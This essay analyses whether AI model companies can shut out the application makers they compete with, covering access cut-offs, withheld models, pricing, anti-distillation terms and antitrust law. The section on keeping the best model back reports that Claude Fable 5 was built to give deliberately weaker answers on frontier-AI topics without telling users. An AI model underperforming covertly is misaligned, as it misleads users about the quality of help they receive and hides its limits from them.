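Firms seem to be collecting a growing share of the value. Users' gains were about fourteen times revenue in the first estimate and 1.3 times in the second. But the two revenue figures probably don't cover the same companies and customers, so the real change could be much smaller. Most people still pay nothing. Agrawal estimates that OpenAI earns $12 to $15 a year per ChatGPT user, while Google's parent company earns $90 to $100 per user, mainly from advertising.

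The estimates of users' gains are rough. A minority of people ask for very large sums, which pulls the average far above what a typical user would accept. The surveys also leave out businesses' gains, some of which reach their customers as lower prices.

Any one company would find it hard to capture the gain, because the surveys measure how much people would want in return for giving up every AI tool at once. A person who would want $50 to go without chatbots for a month might want only $2 to use Gemini instead of ChatGPT. OpenAI could charge that person, who keeps the other $48 as long as the two companies compete, about $2 more than Google does.

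## Can model companies shut out the customers they compete with?

Competition among model companies helps an application maker only if at least one of them will sell it a good model. Anthropic said in its October 2026 share filing that it may compete with application makers "from time to time" in "select categories", according to Tech.eu's *Anthropic says may compete with application layer startups* (2026). That wording leaves Anthropic free to enter almost any market. By June 2026 it had already released 13 tools for particular industries or kinds of work, and it no longer always warned customers before competing with them, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Vertical Software Rollout Threatens Enterprise AI Builders* (2026).

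A supplier in this position can refuse to sell its model to a competitor, sell it only after its own product has it, or sell a weaker version than its own product uses. It can also charge the competitor more than it effectively charges its own product, or use what it learns from the competitor's business.

### Cutting off access

In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's access to Claude with less than five days' notice, while OpenAI was reportedly negotiating to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. A spokesperson said Anthropic was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships", according to The Verge's *Popular AI apps get caught in the crosshairs of Anthropic and OpenAI*. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI.

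Kaplan's explanation fits the facts better than the possibility that Anthropic wanted to weaken Windsurf as a competitor to Claude Code. After OpenAI's purchase fell through that July, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, bought Windsurf instead. Anthropic soon restored Windsurf's access, even though Windsurf still competed with Claude Code and now belonged to another competitor.

The next two companies Anthropic cut off made their own models. In the summer of 2025 it ended OpenAI's access to Claude. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Yanks OpenAI’s Access to Claude Model*, OpenAI had been comparing Claude with its own models, and replied that this was standard practice and that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. In January 2026 Anthropic cut off engineers at xAI, who had been using Claude through Cursor.

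OpenAI then took a similar step against Cursor. On August 28, 2026, two weeks after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, OpenAI gave notice that it would end its contract with Cursor, proposed November 12 as the last day, and immediately stopped supplying new models. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before.

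Cursor could cope fairly easily with losing its supply of OpenAI models. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said that they handled about 5% of its traffic, according to State of AI's *OpenAI Cut Cursor Off Over Musk* (2026). Developers could still connect their own OpenAI accounts to Cursor and pay OpenAI directly. Constantin's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) reported that Cursor was also already offering Grok 4.5, a model it had built with SpaceX's AI division.

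Within hours of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor. State of AI suggests two reasons. Claude was the most heavily used family of models in Cursor, so Anthropic had far more revenue to lose than OpenAI did. And since May, Anthropic had been renting computers from SpaceX, Cursor's new owner.

### Keeping the best model back

A supplier can also keep selling to a customer while reserving its best model for itself, which is harder to notice than cutting the customer off. In April 2026 the investor Martin Casado predicted that soon only model companies would have access to the most powerful models, and everyone else would get smaller versions. The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap* notes that Casado sits on Cursor's board. In June it also described a report by The Information that developers feared Anthropic would save its best technology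 for its own applications.

Claude Fable 5, released that month, gave them a reason to worry. Anthropic had designed it to give weaker answers, without telling the user, when asked about building frontier language models or the chips that run them. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations (quoted in Willison, 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*). After a day of protests, Anthropic apologized and agreed to make the restriction visible, but did not remove it (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

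The restriction did not cover ordinary applications, so a company building invoice software would have got the full model. But secrecy made it hard for customers to check this. If a supplier sometimes weakens answers without saying so, a customer who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model failed or the supplier weakened the answer deliberately.

Anthropic said it was concerned that models could speed up their own development. The policy adviser Dean Ball wrote that the secrecy strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopolistic behavior. Safety and limiting competition are both plausible motives, because the firms best able to build a dangerous model are also Anthropic's competitors.

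Whom a restriction covers helps show whether its aim is safety or commercial advantage. A safety restriction should cover anyone who might misuse the model, including people who will never compete with the supplier, while a commercial one should cover competitors even when their work is harmless. Whether the company restricts its own use is weaker evidence, since it may reasonably trust its own controls more than a stranger's.

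| Restriction in 2026 | Main reason given | Company's own use |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's limits on frontier AI development | Models could speed up AI development | Anthropic could still use its models for this work |
| US government order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | National security | Anthropic's foreign employees lost access too |
| Mythos 5 for selected partners only | Skill at hacking | Anthropic put it in its own code-scanning service |
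| Strongest models kept internal (under debate) | Employees doubt that release would be safe | Staff could go on using them |

The government order is the clearest case of a restriction without a commercial motive. A few days after Fable 5's release, the government told Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using it and Mythos 5, the more powerful version. Anthropic had to disable both models for every customer and fought the order, according to *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* (Thompson, 2026). The government also pressed Anthropic and OpenAI to release some new models in stages and get each customer approved, according to *Anthropico和OpenAI会停止向企业出售他们最先进的AI技术吗？*, 龙's summary of The Information's August reporting.

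Mythos 5 is a harder case. Anthropic first offered it only to selected partners, while the public got Fable 5. Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic added Mythos 5 to a service that scans companies' code for security flaws. A rival security company without access to Mythos 5 would have to compete using a weaker model. But Anthropic also has a good safety reason for the difference in access, because it can control what the scanning service does much more tightly than requests through an API.

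The gap was small for most other work. According to early Anthropic data quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, over 95% of Fable 5 sessions never switched to a weaker model, and in those sessions Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5.

The gap could become much larger. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that staff at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. It could also give a company an unintended commercial advantage. If Anthropic's programmers used an unreleased model to improve Claude Code, Cursor would face a better competitor and be unable to buy access to the same model.

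### Prices and information

The price gap between model companies' products and those of their customers has partly closed since Claude Code's cheap subscriptions squeezed Cursor. Anthropic now charges large companies $20 a month for each employee's account, plus API prices for usage. OpenAI moved to similar pricing for Codex in April 2026.

Even if a model company charges every customer the same API price, its own competing products can cost less to provide. Suppose it charges the maker of a legal application $50 for model use that costs $15 to supply, and the maker spends another $20 on staff and software. The maker has to charge at least $70 to cover its costs. If the model company sells an identical product and also spends $20 on staff and software, its total cost is $35, so it can charge $60 and earn $25.

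The model company would have earned $35 per customer by supplying the maker, so it loses $10 on each customer it wins from the maker with the $60 price. It gains overall only if the low price also attracts new users, or if the maker goes out of business and it can raise the price later.

Customers also worry about what model companies learn from them. In mid-2026 Anthropic, which already sold its models to the drug companies Sanofi and Novo Nordisk, announced it would develop drugs itself. Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, said businesses should ask whether they were giving model companies their data on top of paying fees. BetaKit's *Does Anthropic want to eat your business?* (2026) notes that Karp and the other leading critics had interests in Anthropic's competitors.

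Anthropic's standard business terms say it won't train its models on customers' content. But it can still learn from their bills without reading that content. If a customer's bill grows from $1 million to $10 million in a year, Anthropic knows before most competitors do that people want the customer's product.

Partnerships can reveal even more. According to The Decoder, Anthropic asked the design companies Figma and Canva to be partners weeks before it launched Claude Design, then added features that made the product a direct competitor. Figma withdrew from the partnership, and its chief executive accused Anthropic of not being consistently candid. The complaint is about late notice and isn't evidence that Anthropic used Figma's data.

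### When refusing to sell pays

Suppose a model company makes a $20 profit on each person who uses its model through an independent application, and $60 on each user of its own competing product. If it cuts the application off, it loses $20 for each of the application's users and gains $60 for each one who switches to its own product.

Suppose a model company earns $20 per user by supplying a competing product, and would earn $60 from each user who switched to its own. If it refuses to supply the competitor and a quarter of the users switch, it gains an average of $15 per user and loses $20, leaving it $5 worse off. If 40% switch, it gains $24 and comes out $4 ahead. It breaks even when a third switch.

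When rival models are available, a smaller share of an application's users switch away from it, because it can keep running without its old supplier. The table uses invented shares for an application with 100 users.

| Other models the application can use | Stay with the application | Switch to the model company's product | Go elsewhere | Model company's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None good enough | 0 | 40 | 60 | +$400 |
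| A rival company's model | 55 | 25 | 20 | −$500 |
| A rival's model and a good open-weight one | 75 | 15 | 10 | −$1,100 |

An application maker that switches to a rival company's model could be cut off again if that company later enters the same market. An open-weight model also avoids this risk, because nobody can remotely withdraw a copy the maker has downloaded.

A shortage of computing power makes it cheaper for a model company to drop a customer, whatever its reason for choosing that customer. If the company can sell half of the freed capacity to others at the same profit, refusing costs it only $10 per user, which pays even if just a quarter switch. Anthropic's remark about capacity when it restricted Windsurf may therefore have been more than an excuse.

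A model company can profit from delaying a customer's access to a new model even when refusing access wouldn't be profitable. Suppose it withholds its newest model from the maker of a competing product for six months, and five of the maker's 100 users switch to the model company's product to get it. The company earns an extra $40 from each, or $200. If the other 95 use the older model slightly less and each bring in $1 less, the company loses $95 and still gains $105 overall. But if the maker moves ten of those 95 users to a rival's model in response, the company loses the $200 those ten brought in and $85 from the remaining 85, so the delay costs it $85.

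Other customers may also become worried. Suppose the model company serves 1,000 users through ten equally large applications. Shutting out one application earns it $400 if 40% of that application's users switch. If the other nine makers then move 3% of their work to other suppliers as a precaution, the model company loses $540, which is more than it gained.

龙 reports that Harvey, like Cursor, began training its own models to reduce its dependence on Anthropic and OpenAI. Developers who use OpenRouter can also switch models easily. Pollak (2026), in *AI Intelligence Briefing*, reports that the service had 8 million users and more than 400 models when the payments company Stripe was reportedly about to buy it in August.

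The same arithmetic helps explain what OpenAI and Anthropic decided about Cursor in August. OpenAI risked losing only about 5% of Cursor's traffic, and could win some of it back from developers who connected their own accounts. Anthropic had much more to lose. This doesn't prove that either company decided on these grounds, and OpenAI said its reason was distrust of Musk's companies.

### Terms against competing products

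Training a substitute for a supplier's model is harder if the contract forbids using that model to do it. OpenAI and Google place restrictions on using their models' answers to train competing models. State of AI reports that Anthropic's terms go further and bar customers from building products that compete with its services.

Read literally, Anthropic's terms could put a customer in breach even if the customer changed nothing. For example, a legal application that didn't compete with any Anthropic product in 2025 would have started to when Anthropic released its legal plugin in January 2026. Anthropic has kept selling to companies that make such applications, but the wording gives it grounds to stop.

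The ban on training protects the supplier's sales. Suppose a maker pays $1 million a month for a model's answers, saves them, and uses them to train a smaller model that does the same work for $200,000 a month. The supplier then loses a $1 million-a-month customer. The ban makes such substitutes harder to build, so a larger share of users would switch if the supplier refused to sell.

Engineers call this kind of copying distillation, and there is also a safety argument against it. Anthropic warned in an August 2026 risk report, quoted by 龙, that a distilled model could inherit the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. The argument is strongest for models that are good at hacking or biology, and much weaker for a small model that only sorts invoices.

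A former Anthropic researcher told The Information that it was basically impossible to prevent distillation altogether. A product maker can also stay within the terms by training an open-weight model on its own users' behavior, much as Cursor did. If open-weight models remain only months behind the best closed models, the ban will slow product makers down but won't keep them dependent on the model companies.

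### What the law requires

American law generally lets a company choose its customers, even if it is a monopolist. The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985). The Supreme Court ruled against a ski resort that had ended a profitable joint ticket with its smaller neighbor and seemed willing to lose money to hurt that neighbor. The court later described the case as close to the limit of what the law covers. In 2021 a federal judge ruled that Facebook's policy of refusing API access to competing apps was lawful.

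The 2001 antitrust ruling against Microsoft doesn't help customers who are shut out much, because it mostly concerned restrictions on how other companies distributed Netscape's browser. Price squeezes are also hard to challenge. In *linkLine* (2009), the Supreme Court held that a supplier with no duty to sell to a rival has no duty to leave the rival a profit margin, as long as the supplier's retail price isn't predatory.

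A customer would also have to prove that the model company had monopoly power. BetaKit puts Anthropic's share of the enterprise market at 41%, which American courts would normally consider too low. A customer could argue for a narrower market, such as expensive models, where Anthropic has a 94% share in one dataset. Anthropic could answer that OpenAI's models are close substitutes and that the lead changes every few months.

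Anthropic's legal form adds little protection for customers. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. But under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, so a customer that Anthropic cuts off can't sue on those grounds.

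European law is more favorable to customers, provided the supplier is dominant. Under the traditional test, from the 1998 case *Bronner*, a dominant firm had to supply a competitor only if the competitor could not do without the product, refusal was likely to eliminate all competition from that competitor, and the firm had no good justification. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice relaxed this test for platforms already opened to other companies. Google had kept an Italian app for finding car-charging stations off Android Auto, its system for car screens. The court held that such a refusal could be illegal even though the app could survive without Android Auto.

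Like Android Auto, a model API is built for others to use. The court also allowed refusals that protect a platform's security, so a model company could defend a restriction on hacking tools more easily than one on design software. But the Italian app's owner had asked for access in 2018, and the dispute took longer to reach the court's ruling than Cursor took to go from its first sales to a $60 billion sale.

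The EU's Digital Markets Act is meant to be faster because it sets rules in advance for very large platforms, called gatekeepers. Gatekeepers may not use business customers' private data to compete with them, a practice Karp was worried about. But the act covers ten kinds of service, including operating systems, search engines, virtual assistants and cloud computing, and AI models are not on the list. The seven companies named as gatekeepers by 2024 included Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. ChatGPT could fit the definition of a search engine or virtual assistant more easily than an API for developers could.

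Since September 2025, another European law, the Data Act, has required cloud providers to help customers who want to move to a competitor. It doesn't require a provider to keep selling to a customer it wants to drop.

European regulators have acted most directly on access to WhatsApp, where model companies are the ones shut out. In October 2025 Meta changed WhatsApp's terms to exclude businesses whose main product is a general-purpose chatbot. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot had to leave by January 15, 2026, while Meta's own chatbot stayed. Meta said the chatbots strained a system it had built for businesses to answer their customers.

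Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms in Italy in December 2025, and the European Commission opened an investigation covering the rest of the European Economic Area. In February 2026 the Commission told Meta that it intended to order the company to restore access during the investigation. In March Meta offered to let competing chatbots back in for a year if they paid a fee.

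Such a fee could exclude competitors almost as effectively as a ban. Suppose it is 5 cents a message and a typical user sends 100 messages a month. The chatbot's owner would then pay €5 a month for that user. If only one user in twenty pays for the chatbot, at €20 a month, revenue averages €1 per user. Meta can avoid this loss on its own chatbot because it would be paying the fee to itself.
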